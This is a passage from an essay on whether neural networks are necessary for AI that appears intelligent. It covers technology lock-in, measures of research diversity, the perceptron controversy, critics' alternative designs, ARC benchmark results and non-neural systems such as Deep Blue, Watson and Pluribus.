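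Margolis and Liebowitz think harmful lock-in is rare, because somebody can usually profit by preventing it. If a company owned B, it could pay people to adopt it. While A still offered 10 points, the company would need to give the first ten adopters 6 points each and the next ten 3 points each, or 90 points in all. If a hundred people eventually used B, they would each get 34 points instead of 20, a total gain of 1,400. Adopters with some foresight might not need paying, since they would expect others to join them.

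These remedies don't work so well for AI research. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies, and many research ideas are free to copy, so whoever paid for the first adopters of a rival method would struggle to keep the reward. Researchers also don't have the table, so they can't look up what symbolic methods would achieve after another thousand careers of work. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that people who lack information often make reasonable choices they later regret, and deny only that such cases show a market failure. A critic of the necessity claim needs only that concession, because the claim depends on whether B would have worked, not on whether neglecting it was foolish.

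The model can't show that a technology like B exists. Arthur chose numbers in which the technology that starts out worse improves faster, and Margolis and Liebowitz note that lock-in to an inferior technology depends on this. If B's payoffs were 4, 5 and 6 and A's were 10, 11 and 12, A would be the right choice however many people adopted it.

### Has AI research become narrower?

If researchers are becoming locked in, their work should become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers by category and characteristic terms, then used an algorithm to group words into topics based on which words appear in the same abstracts. After they removed the uninformative topics, 557 remained.

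They measured diversity in three ways. The first is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version of this measure is the sum of the squares of each topic's share, which is 0.10 for ten equal topics and 0.83 when one topic has 91 per cent of the papers and nine have 1 per cent each. The second combines evenness with how different the topics are, judged by how rarely they appear together. The third is based only on the differences between topics, regardless of their popularity.

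On the two measures that include popularity, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third measure followed a different course, which varied with its settings. Repeating the analysis with another topic algorithm and another definition of AI gave broadly similar results, though diversity declined in some cases. The levelling off falls short of the clear narrowing that lock-in would suggest.

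The evidence about money is mixed too. Companies accounted for around 10 per cent of participation in AI research, about ten times their share in other fields. When Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers, those involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Company research leaned towards advertising, recommendation systems and making GPUs run faster, as one would expect if companies choose topics for their commercial usefulness.

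The pattern is weaker for individual organisations. A comparison of 188 organisations, adjusted for how many papers each produced, gave 18 estimates of the difference in research diversity between companies and other institutions. Only five were more than twice their standard error, though all five showed companies as less diverse. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, as were Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. If this is right, profit isn't the only thing that narrows research.

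A bigger problem with using these figures here is that they measure the diversity of topics rather than methods. When researchers take deep learning from image recognition into medicine and security, they add topics even if they all use the same method. Diversity rose fastest while deep learning was taking over. The share of topics linked to symbolic techniques did fall, which is closer to the kind of evidence that would support the lock-in argument. The data also end before the boom in large language models that followed ChatGPT.

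In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) describe today's dominant models as products of particular business models, infrastructure and political priorities rather than neutral results of technical progress. But this is a starting point for their analysis, so it doesn't add to the measurements by Klinger and colleagues.

### The perceptron controversy

Neural networks have also lost out in this process. In the popular version, Minsky and Papert ended research on them in 1969 by proving in *Perceptrons* that they couldn't work, and the funding went to symbolic AI.

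The best-known limitation of a single perceptron is that it can't detect whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. A perceptron with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$ outputs yes when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds $t$. Two zeros must give no, so $t$ can't be negative. Either input alone must give yes, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t$, so two ones also give yes when they should give no. The problem can be solved by adding a middle layer in which one unit detects "at least one" and another detects "both", because the output unit can then subtract "both" from "at least one".

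The proof applied only to networks with a single layer, but people took it to apply to all networks. In his Daedalus essay, Papert said that more than half the book was about surprising things that perceptrons *can* do, and that he and Minsky wanted to know which tasks suit which machines. For example, a small perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can determine whether a figure is a single connected object. He also admitted that he had felt some hostility and had thought networks were a waste of research money.

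Papert blamed the misreading on the field's search for a universal mechanism, which made any limit look like proof of general failure. In his account, funding made this worse, because by 1969 there was serious money in AI and sponsors liked to hear that their investment would pay off well beyond the immediate product. This point is unflattering to both camps, and anyone raising money to scale up neural networks today has the same incentive.

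He was unimpressed by the revival of the 1980s. One celebrated network needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn the two-input task above. He warned that such results came from toy problems and predicted, wrongly, that networks would scale very badly.

### Winning from behind

If lock-in explains the lead of neural networks, it also has to be consistent with how they overtook symbolic AI, which had the funding, the prestige and the specialised machines in the early 1980s. In Arthur's table, a technology that nobody uses never gets its first user. Home video recorders seem a closer parallel. Margolis and Liebowitz point out that Betamax had a two-year head start over VHS, and that buyers switched anyway because VHS tapes could record for longer. A technology that overtakes an established rival probably has some real advantage.

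A supporter of the hardware lottery can answer that the networks had outside help. Once a hundred people use A, the next newcomer will choose B only if something adds more than 16 points to B's payoff. GPUs, which gamers paid for, might have added that much. But anyone could buy the chips, and they only helped methods that could turn cheap multiplication into better results. That ability is itself an advantage, at least on the hardware we know how to make.

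Papert rejected the hardware explanation of the 1980s revival altogether. He wrote that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. He attributed the revival to intellectual fashion, including the growing prestige of biology. Fashion may well explain why people became interested in networks again, but it can't explain why large networks went on to beat their rivals in open contests after 2012, because those contests gave no credit for popularity.

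The success of neural networks in the early 2010s is therefore decent evidence that they were better than their rivals at the time, given the chips then available. The size of their lead since then is much weaker evidence, because it also reflects the money, data and people that success attracted. However, some rivals were also well supported, such as Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand as explicit rules.

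The comeback of neural networks also gives hope to researchers whose methods are now out of favour. Klinger and colleagues open their paper with a remark from a 2017 interview with Joshua Tenenbaum, who works on other approaches to AI. He took inspiration from backpropagation, which for decades was attractive mathematics that produced few results, until computers and engineering caught up. He hoped the same would happen to his own work, though he thought it might take "another couple decades".

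## The case that neural networks alone are not enough

People who doubt that today's AI will reach general intelligence disagree about what is needed instead, although journalists often quote them together. Some want a new kind of neural network. Others want to add explicit rules, programs or search to neural networks, or to do without the networks altogether. Only the second group denies that neural networks are the route to intelligence, and even they mostly mean that networks are not enough on their own, since hybrid systems usually include a neural network.

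### Critics who want different networks

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the best-known critics of large language models (LLMs). *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by Alliancy in September 2026, reports his view that LLMs are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen around it and how its own actions would change that. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design therefore predicts a compressed description of the next scene that leaves out such details, and it chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. All of this runs on neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so if LeCun is right, human-level intelligence would still come from neural networks, though of a different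 kind from LLMs.

LeCun also opposes adding symbolic AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that he has called neurosymbolic approaches, which combine symbolic AI with neural networks, "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One difficulty is that gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, while a logical rule is either satisfied or broken. Logic tensor networks address this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so a small change in a weight can make a statement slightly truer.

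Other critics want networks that are more like brains. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* describes a white paper in which LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others argued that neuroscience should continue to drive progress in AI. The white paper recommends learning more from biological neural networks, which is not the case against neural networks that the article's title suggests.

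Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, departs further from current practice by giving up both gradient descent and finely adjustable weights. His system represents each piece of information as a small set of active units, about 1 per cent of the total. With 2,000 units and 20 active at a time, there are about $4 \times 10^{47}$ possible sets, whereas a scheme with one unit per item could represent only 2,000 items. Two random sets share 20 × 20 / 2,000 = 0.2 units on average, so the system can usually recognise a set from a fragment of it. It learns by switching connections on. It does no matrix multiplication, so GPUs would hardly help it, and Overmann proposes memory chips that do the computing themselves. The system is a rival to deep learning, but it is still a neural network by the definition used here, because it consists of many simple units whose connections (1 for on, 0 for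 off) depend on training.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The most widely quoted evidence of expert doubt mixes these groups together. It comes from a survey that a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, conducted of its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53 per cent were in North America.

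Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a finding about scaling up large language models, which is narrower than the question. LeCun and Overmann could both have answered "very unlikely" without contradicting their views. The figure shows that researchers doubted current methods in early 2025, but not how many doubted neural networks.

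Another question addressed this more directly by asking for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said 50 per cent or more, and the other 38.2 per cent said 25 per cent or less. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55 per cent of them chose reasoning, so the majority was probably about 160 people. People who work on reasoning may also favour symbolic methods more than their colleagues do.

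It is also unclear whether "50 per cent symbolic" means half the code, half the computation or half the ideas, and AlphaGo would get a different percentage on each measure. Only 23.7 per cent of participants thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, which suggests that many of those who want symbolic techniques don't consider them part of the definition of reasoning. Most of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would need a large symbolic contribution. That is a more careful summary than the one in Scientific American, which wrote that the "vast majority" of members had said neural networks alone would not be enough.

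The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel behind the report identified, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. These weaknesses are reasons to want something new, but either a better neural network or a symbolic system could provide it.

### Rules that apply to anything

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack variables, which are placeholders that anything can fill. For example, "the output is whatever the input is" is a rule with a variable. Marcus illustrated the problem by training a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. A person who sees 1010 become 1010 and 0110 become 0110 will copy 1111 correctly, but the network typically outputs 1110.

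This happens because gradient descent does not change a weight when its input is 0, as in the cheese festival example. The last digit is 0 throughout training, so the weights leading from it never change, and the output unit for that digit learns to give 0 every time. Neither more examples of the same kind nor a larger network of the same design would help.

Marcus wants a hybrid system in which symbols handle rules like this one. The usual response is that engineers can design the network to use the same weights for every digit, as convolution does for every part of a picture. Learning to copy the first digit then also teaches it to copy the last. Transformers share weights across the words of a text in a similar way. Marcus can reply that such a network has acquired variables, so symbols were necessary. He may well be right, but a neural network would then be a way of getting symbols. LeCun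 and the philosopher Jacob Browning argue that networks can learn to manipulate symbols from examples, without anyone building the rules in.

In 2023 Gary Marcus and Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, published a test of GPT-3's grasp of logical structure. They asked it to translate into Cyc's formal language a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked impressive at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object. GPT-3's successors routinely write working programs in formal languages, so the test is now weak evidence about what networks can learn.

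The argument about data is stronger. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, worked on systems that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. According to Mao, a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy. Her system uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about how they are related. It needs 70,000 examples to match that accuracy, and with 7,000 it reaches 92 per cent.

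This saving depends on knowing in advance what kind of structure the problem has, which is easy for coloured blocks but hard for most real-world problems. Mao's supervisor, Leslie Kaelbling, thinks symbols are useful only in some places. "People love their children" is a reasonable rule with exceptions, and she thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea. Sutton goes further and told Nature that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". By his reasoning in *The Bitter Lesson*, Mao's advantage should disappear as computation gets cheaper, but that doesn't help someone building a robot, which can't collect 700,000 examples of every new chore.

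### Arguments that scale cannot help

In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues that neural networks in general, not just language models, are a poor basis for general intelligence. His first argument is that a network's inputs and outputs have a fixed format. A network that takes in a Go board can't start taking in speech, and changing its input layer means training it again. This did limit the game-playing systems he discusses, but people also have fixed senses and muscles, so a fixed format doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence. The limitation matters much less for a system that reads and writes text, because text can describe a Go position, ask a question or give a command to another program.

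Sublime then argues that gradient descent needs an error measure with a slope, which many tasks lack. A computer program, for example, either passes a test or fails it. But in reinforcement learning only the network's probabilities have to be smooth. Suppose a network with one adjustable number $\theta$ gives the right answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $p$, and its slope is $p(1-p)$. The training program can estimate this slope without any information about how the test works. It records the slope of $\log p$, which is $1-p$, after each success and 0 after each failure, so the average is again $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.2, a fifth of the attempts give 0.8 and the average is 0.16.

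The original AlphaGo, one of Sublime's examples, used this method to learn from games scored only as wins or losses. The method fails when the network never succeeds, because every record is then 0. It also needs a way to check answers, which is easy for a proof and difficult for a political strategy.

He also thinks self-training must eventually stop producing gains. In his model, a trained network can handle a wider range of problems than its examples covered, but the margin shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. This doesn't establish a limit, because gains that shrink towards zero can still add up to any amount, as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots$ does. Even if there is a limit, it may be far above human ability, as it was for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself.

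Sublime has a stronger argument about learning speed. AlphaGo Zero played 196 million games, which he estimates would take a person about 44,750 years. AlphaStar, a network from the same company that beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II, could at first play only on maps it knew, while even weak human players adjust easily to a new map. These examples show that the networks learned slowly and narrowly, but not that every network must. A language model already trained on a vast amount of text can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Sublime expects deep learning to remain the dominant AI technology for decades, so he could accept the next-system claim if human-level AI arrived within that time, though he thinks it is a long way off.

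Bui (2025) draws the stronger conclusion in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that general intelligence cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms "regardless of scale". Part of the case is philosophical and draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but can answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His conclusion applies to every program, including symbolic ones, and concerns understanding rather than behaviour. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to expect a different kind of program to behave more intelligently.

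Bui also calls neural networks "static function approximators" that can't reorganise themselves. A trained network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but so do a processor's circuits, and a processor can still run any program because it can read from a memory and write to it. A language model that keeps notes has this kind of memory, though experiments have to test how well it uses that memory. Bui, too, wants to keep neural networks, but inside a richer framework.

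### The ARC tests

François Chollet designed a series of tests for this dispute. He thinks deep learning is good at filling in gaps between training examples, but that solving an unfamiliar problem requires assembling a new program from familiar parts. Searching blindly for that program takes far too long, so he wants to use neural networks to suggest which programs to try. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and introduces the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure it.

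An ARC task shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the largest shape in every grid might turn red. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and even a 3-by-3 answer has a billion possibilities, so guessing is very unlikely to work. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

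*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks without a neural network. The winning entry searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations for ones that reproduced the examples. Here too, the number of combinations grows quickly, since 100 operations give a million three-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. Even so, most of the leading entries over the next three years used the same method. Language models did badly on these tasks, however large they were.

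In 2024 deep learning took the lead. The breakthrough was test-time training, which means training a network a little more on the examples in each task before it answers. This reached 53.5 per cent on the private tasks. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that language models could also make progress by writing out long chains of reasoning. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids but needs several steps of reasoning. The average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the scores of that May, including these:

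| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020 winner) | Search over hand-written operations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | Language model with a short reasoning budget | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o3 (medium) | Language model with long chains of reasoning | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects (2024 contest) | Neural network with test-time training | 56.0% | 2.5% |

The networks' large lead on the old test vanished on the new one. The paper treats scores below 5 per cent as noise, so none of these systems had really begun to solve ARC-AGI-2. We would expect this if the networks had become good at a type of puzzle without becoming much better at new problems in general. But the setback was brief, as a team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, using test-time training on a fairly small network.

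By July 2026 a model could solve nearly all of the older test, ARC-AGI-1. *Claude Opus 5*, a results page the ARC Prize Foundation published that month, gives Anthropic's model a score of 97.5 per cent. Scores like this overstate how well models handle unfamiliar problems, because developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

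### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the change was meant to test abilities such as exploration, planning and memory. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

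An early preview of ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the scoring matters. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the preview ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, which left a lot of room for trial and error. The full benchmark scores systems on how few actions they need compared with people. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), StochasticGoose led the preview with 12.58 per cent. It was a reinforcement learner built on a convolutional neural network, not a language model.

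People could solve every game in the full version of ARC-AGI-3, while the best frontier systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's new model, Astra, was scored twice on the same day with different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it at each step. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

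Either score is a serious problem for anyone who expected neural networks to fail at unfamiliar games. In April the foundation was still arguing that *ARC-AGI-3* exposed a basic limit. It said that language models reason well only where they have broad knowledge and a way to check answers, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This overstates the difference between models and people. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to pick the right cards to test a rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule of the same form concerns who is old enough to drink beer.

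Chollet's objection to scale alone has held up better. The foundation says that language models that did no extra reasoning or training during the test still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, seven years after its release. Making networks larger was not enough, and people had to find new ways of using and training them, though they didn't have to replace them.

### Are the winners hybrids?

We can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 scores how much of a model's performance comes from the neural network itself. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason, retry ideas and use other software without adding to its action count. It could write a simulation of the game, have an ordinary interpreter search it for a winning sequence of moves, and then play only that sequence. This would be close to what Chollet had in mind, except that a language model would write the programs. When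 o3 appeared, he suggested that even its chains of thought were a kind of program search, carried out in ordinary language.

Some definitions of "hybrid" are very broad. The computer scientist Henry Kautz counts systems that turn words into numbers, process them with a network and turn the results back into words as one type of neurosymbolic AI. By that standard every language model qualifies, and Marcus's proposal has already been realised. A more useful test is to remove a component and see how well the system performs without it. By this test, search plainly contributed a large part of AlphaGo Zero's strength. When DeepMind removed it, the program's rating fell by more than 2,000 points, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one.

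A frontier language model without its code interpreter loses some accuracy in long calculations and can no longer test its code, but it can still converse, translate, explain a joke and write the program. The interpreter does nothing until someone gives it a program. The system's breadth therefore comes almost entirely from the network, although some of its best results depend on using both.

Marcus tends to present the dispute as being settled in his favour, and developers have indeed connected their networks to symbolic tools. But these are mostly general-purpose tools that people also use, such as programming languages and search engines. They contain little of the hand-written knowledge that Cyc's builders thought a machine would need. The systems of late 2026 therefore fit both Marcus's claim that symbols help and Sutton's claim that hand-built knowledge doesn't.

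### What the rival programmes have built

The best evidence that neural networks are not enough would be a general system built differently. Cyc, which has more than 25 million facts and rules, is the oldest candidate still in development. It has been useful in other projects and inspired Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, but it has not become a general intelligence after four decades of work.

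Bennett describes three other designs. The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, is designed to work without ever having enough knowledge or time, and draws uncertain conclusions from whatever evidence it has. In Pei Wang's logic for NARS, each belief has a frequency and a confidence. If three of four observed swans were white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 3/4 and a confidence of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. After 100 swans, the confidence would be 100/101, or about 0.99. NARS can therefore learn something from a single example and keep revising it, which ordinary deep learning does badly. A person can also read its beliefs.

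The Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, or AERA, writes and revises its own small programs as it learns about causes. Hyperon combines probabilistic logic, a large store of linked knowledge and neural networks. Because Hyperon includes neural networks, its success would show that they need to be combined with other methods, but not that they are unnecessary. NARS and AERA would be better tests of whether neural networks are necessary.

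Bennett thinks these designs could do well as demand grows for AI that acts independently, but he gives no test scores for them. None of the three has won an ARC contest, although the contests were open to all methods and the 2020 winner did not need expensive hardware. That counts against them to some extent. Their developers could fairly reply that they have had a tiny fraction of the money and were not designing for coloured grids.

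Overmann's programme is at an earlier stage. He has published working code, with a core of about 50 lines, and applied it to recognising handwritten digits. He says compact systems of this type may yet achieve basic language parsing and generation, so they are well behind the language models of 2020. Hybrids have the best results, as Mao's experiments and AlphaGeometry show, but each of these systems does only one kind of task. AXIOM, which has no neural network, has learned faster than deep learning systems, though only on simple video games.

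## Machines that appear intelligent without neural networks

One good counterexample would refute the historical claim that every system that has so far appeared intelligent is a neural network. A good counterexample contains no neural network, and people who saw it perform found its behaviour intelligent. The best-known candidates are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz machine Watson. The poker program Pluribus may be a better one, because it learned to bluff on its own. AXIOM is less impressive to watch, but it learns several games from screen images.

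### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It chose its moves by tree search, which means following each legal move, each possible reply and so on. Few lines reached checkmate before time ran out, so the program stopped at some depth and scored the positions there. Its scoring formula, called an evaluation function, added up features such as the pieces each side had left, the arrangement of the pawns and the safety of the kings. The program then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

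Suppose the program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +2 and +5 to the program. The opponent would choose the first reply, so the move is worth +2. After the second move, the first reply the program examines leads to a position worth −1. The second move is therefore worth at most −1, so the program rejects it without examining the other replies. With 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, but a program that happens to examine the best moves first needs to score only 1,799 of the final positions.

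Deep Blue used 480 custom-designed chips (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), which together examined well over 100 million chess positions a second. IBM's engineers, with a grandmaster's help, chose the features for its evaluation function and set most of the weights by hand. The function multiplies features by weights and adds up the results, so it slightly resembles the cheese festival perceptron. But a single weighted sum is not a network. If it were, any weighted average, such as a school's average of exam marks, would also count as one. Most of Deep Blue's weights also did not come from training.

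Kasparov's reactions are the best evidence of how Deep Blue's play appeared. After losing a game to an earlier version in February 1996, he wrote in *Time* that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. In the second game of the 1997 match, the machine passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet move that shut down his counterplay. The move seemed so unlike a computer's that he hinted at human help, comparing it to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal. IBM denied that a human had intervened.

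By 2010 Kasparov had changed his mind and wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. This is a clear case of the AI effect. His later view of what intelligence is may be wiser, but the historical claim is about how systems appear, and during the match Kasparov, one of the best judges of chess alive, suspected that a strong human player was choosing the moves.

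### Watson

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The clues cover everything from opera to geography and often depend on puns, so a program can't rely on a list of answers prepared in advance. Watson searched a large store of documents, without using the internet, and collected many candidate answers to each clue. Dozens of scoring programs then looked for evidence about each candidate. One might check whether the candidate was a city if the clue asked for one, while another might look for passages that mentioned it alongside words from the clue.

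Watson used a trained formula to combine these scores into one measure of confidence. A simplified version with two kinds of evidence might give a weight of 3 to supporting passages and 2 to being the right type of answer, then subtract 2 from the total to get $z$. A candidate with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets $z$ = 2.7 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.1, which the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ turns into a confidence of 0.75. A rival with weaker passages but the right type, scoring 0.5 and 1, gets $z$ = 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5 and a confidence of 0.82, so it wins. Watson pressed its buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

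This formula, called logistic regression, has the same mathematical form as one smooth unit in a neural network, so Watson is a slightly less clear counterexample than Deep Blue. But a single unit is not a network, and most of the work went into the programs that supplied the scores. Statisticians had also used logistic regression for decades before Watson, for example to predict which patients would fall ill, without regarding their formulas as models of the brain.

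Watson covered far more subjects than Deep Blue, but it could only find short answers to clues. It could also make mistakes that no human contestant would, such as answering "Toronto" when the category was US cities. John Searle, the philosopher behind the Chinese Room, wrote after the match that Watson didn't know it had won. He was surely right, but his point, like his original argument, concerns understanding, and the programme's viewers were judging Watson by its answers.

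### Learning from regret

Poker requires a skill that chess doesn't, because the players hide their cards from one another. A poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals a strong hand with every bet, whereas a chess move is just as good or bad however often the player makes it.

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play and using no records of human games (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation, is easiest to understand by starting with rock-paper-scissors.

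In rock paper scissors, let a win score 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose you play rock and lose to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied, so your regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won, so your regret for not playing it is 2. Your regret for rock is 0 because you played it. Under regret matching, you choose each action next time with probability proportional to its total regret, so you play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

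Suppose you now play scissors and lose to rock. Rock would have been better by 1 and paper by 2. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives totals of 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so your next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. For a while, your choices will keep shifting in response to your opponent's last few moves. But if both players follow the rule for long enough, each player's *average* play approaches one third for each action, a mixture that no opponent can expect to beat.

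In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. When both players use regret matching in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

A poker hand involves many decisions, and a good choice now depends on later choices. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a separate set of regrets for each decision. On each pass, the program simulates a hand and picks one player's strategy to update. It then reviews that player's decisions and computes what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because all six players are copies of itself, and it has their strategies in memory.

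Regret here is measured against the average result of the player's current mixture of actions, not against the action actually taken. At first a player folds, calls (matches the bet) or raises, each with probability 1/3. Suppose folding would have earned −100 chips, calling 50 and raising 200. The average is 50, so the regrets are −150, 0 and 150. The program treats negative totals as zero when it sets the probabilities, so next time the player always raises. If the other players have adapted and raising now earns −100, while calling still earns 50, calling gains a regret of 150. Raising gains none, because the player now always raises and the average is therefore the result of raising. Calling and raising now both have a total regret of 150, so the player will next choose each half the time.

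Two further tricks make this faster. The first gives later passes more weight, because play in the earliest passes is terrible and their regrets would otherwise linger. After 100 passes, the first pass would have 1 per cent of the influence under equal weighting, but it has only about 0.02 per cent when each pass is weighted in proportion to its number. The second trick is to ignore most actions with very bad regrets in 95 per cent of passes. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the first trick sped up learning about threefold and the second about twofold.

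### Making poker small enough

The full game is much too big to keep a separate set of regrets for every decision. The last betting round alone has 2,428,287,420 strategically different combinations of private and shared cards. Pluribus sorted them into 200 groups of similar situations, about 12 million to a group, and learned one strategy for each group and sequence of bets. It also considered at most 14 raise sizes at any decision. The researchers picked those sizes by hand, based on what earlier versions of the program had tended to use.

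Learning took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting this much computing would have cost about $144. This produced a complete but coarse strategy, which they call the blueprint.

During play, Pluribus follows the blueprint in most first-round situations and then searches for a better strategy. A chess-style search doesn't work because it gives each position at the end of the search a single fixed value, when that value depends on how the other side responds to your habits. Rock-paper-scissors again shows the problem. If your opponent plays each action a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 to you, so a program that looks one move ahead could choose rock every time. Once the opponent notices and switches to paper, rock is worth −1.

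Pluribus lets every player choose among four ways of playing on from the point where its search stops. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. The program makes the folding version by multiplying the chance of folding by five and then rescaling. A player who would fold 20 per cent of the time, call 50 per cent and raise 30 per cent would instead fold 56 per cent, call 28 per cent and raise 17 per cent. A plan that works against only one style then does worse in the search, because opponents can switch to another.

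The program first works out what it would do with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, then looks up the pair it has, so that its play doesn't reveal its cards. The search takes between 1 and 33 seconds and runs on two ordinary processors. AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs when it played Lee Sedol in 2016.

### How good was it?

Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in poker winnings, played against one copy of Pluribus. Five of them played on each of 12 days, for a total of 10,000 hands. They shared $50,000 according to their results, which gave them an incentive to play well. They used aliases but knew which player was Pluribus, and could study how it played throughout.

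Pluribus won an average of $4.80 per hand, or 4.8% of the big blind, a compulsory bet of $100. Facebook AI (2019), which worked on the program with Carnegie Mellon University, describes this as more than professionals usually expect to win even when some of their opponents are amateurs.

Luck is a serious problem in such a match, so the researchers corrected for the cards. When Pluribus was dealt a very strong hand, for example, they subtracted roughly what such a hand is normally worth. This cut the variance about ninefold, and so cut the standard error to about a third. The standard error was still 25 thousandths, so a win rate of 48 thousandths is 1.9 standard errors above zero. A player who was only as good as the professionals would do at least that well 2.8 per cent of the time. If the researchers had tested for a difference in either direction, the figure would have been 5.6 per cent,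 just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

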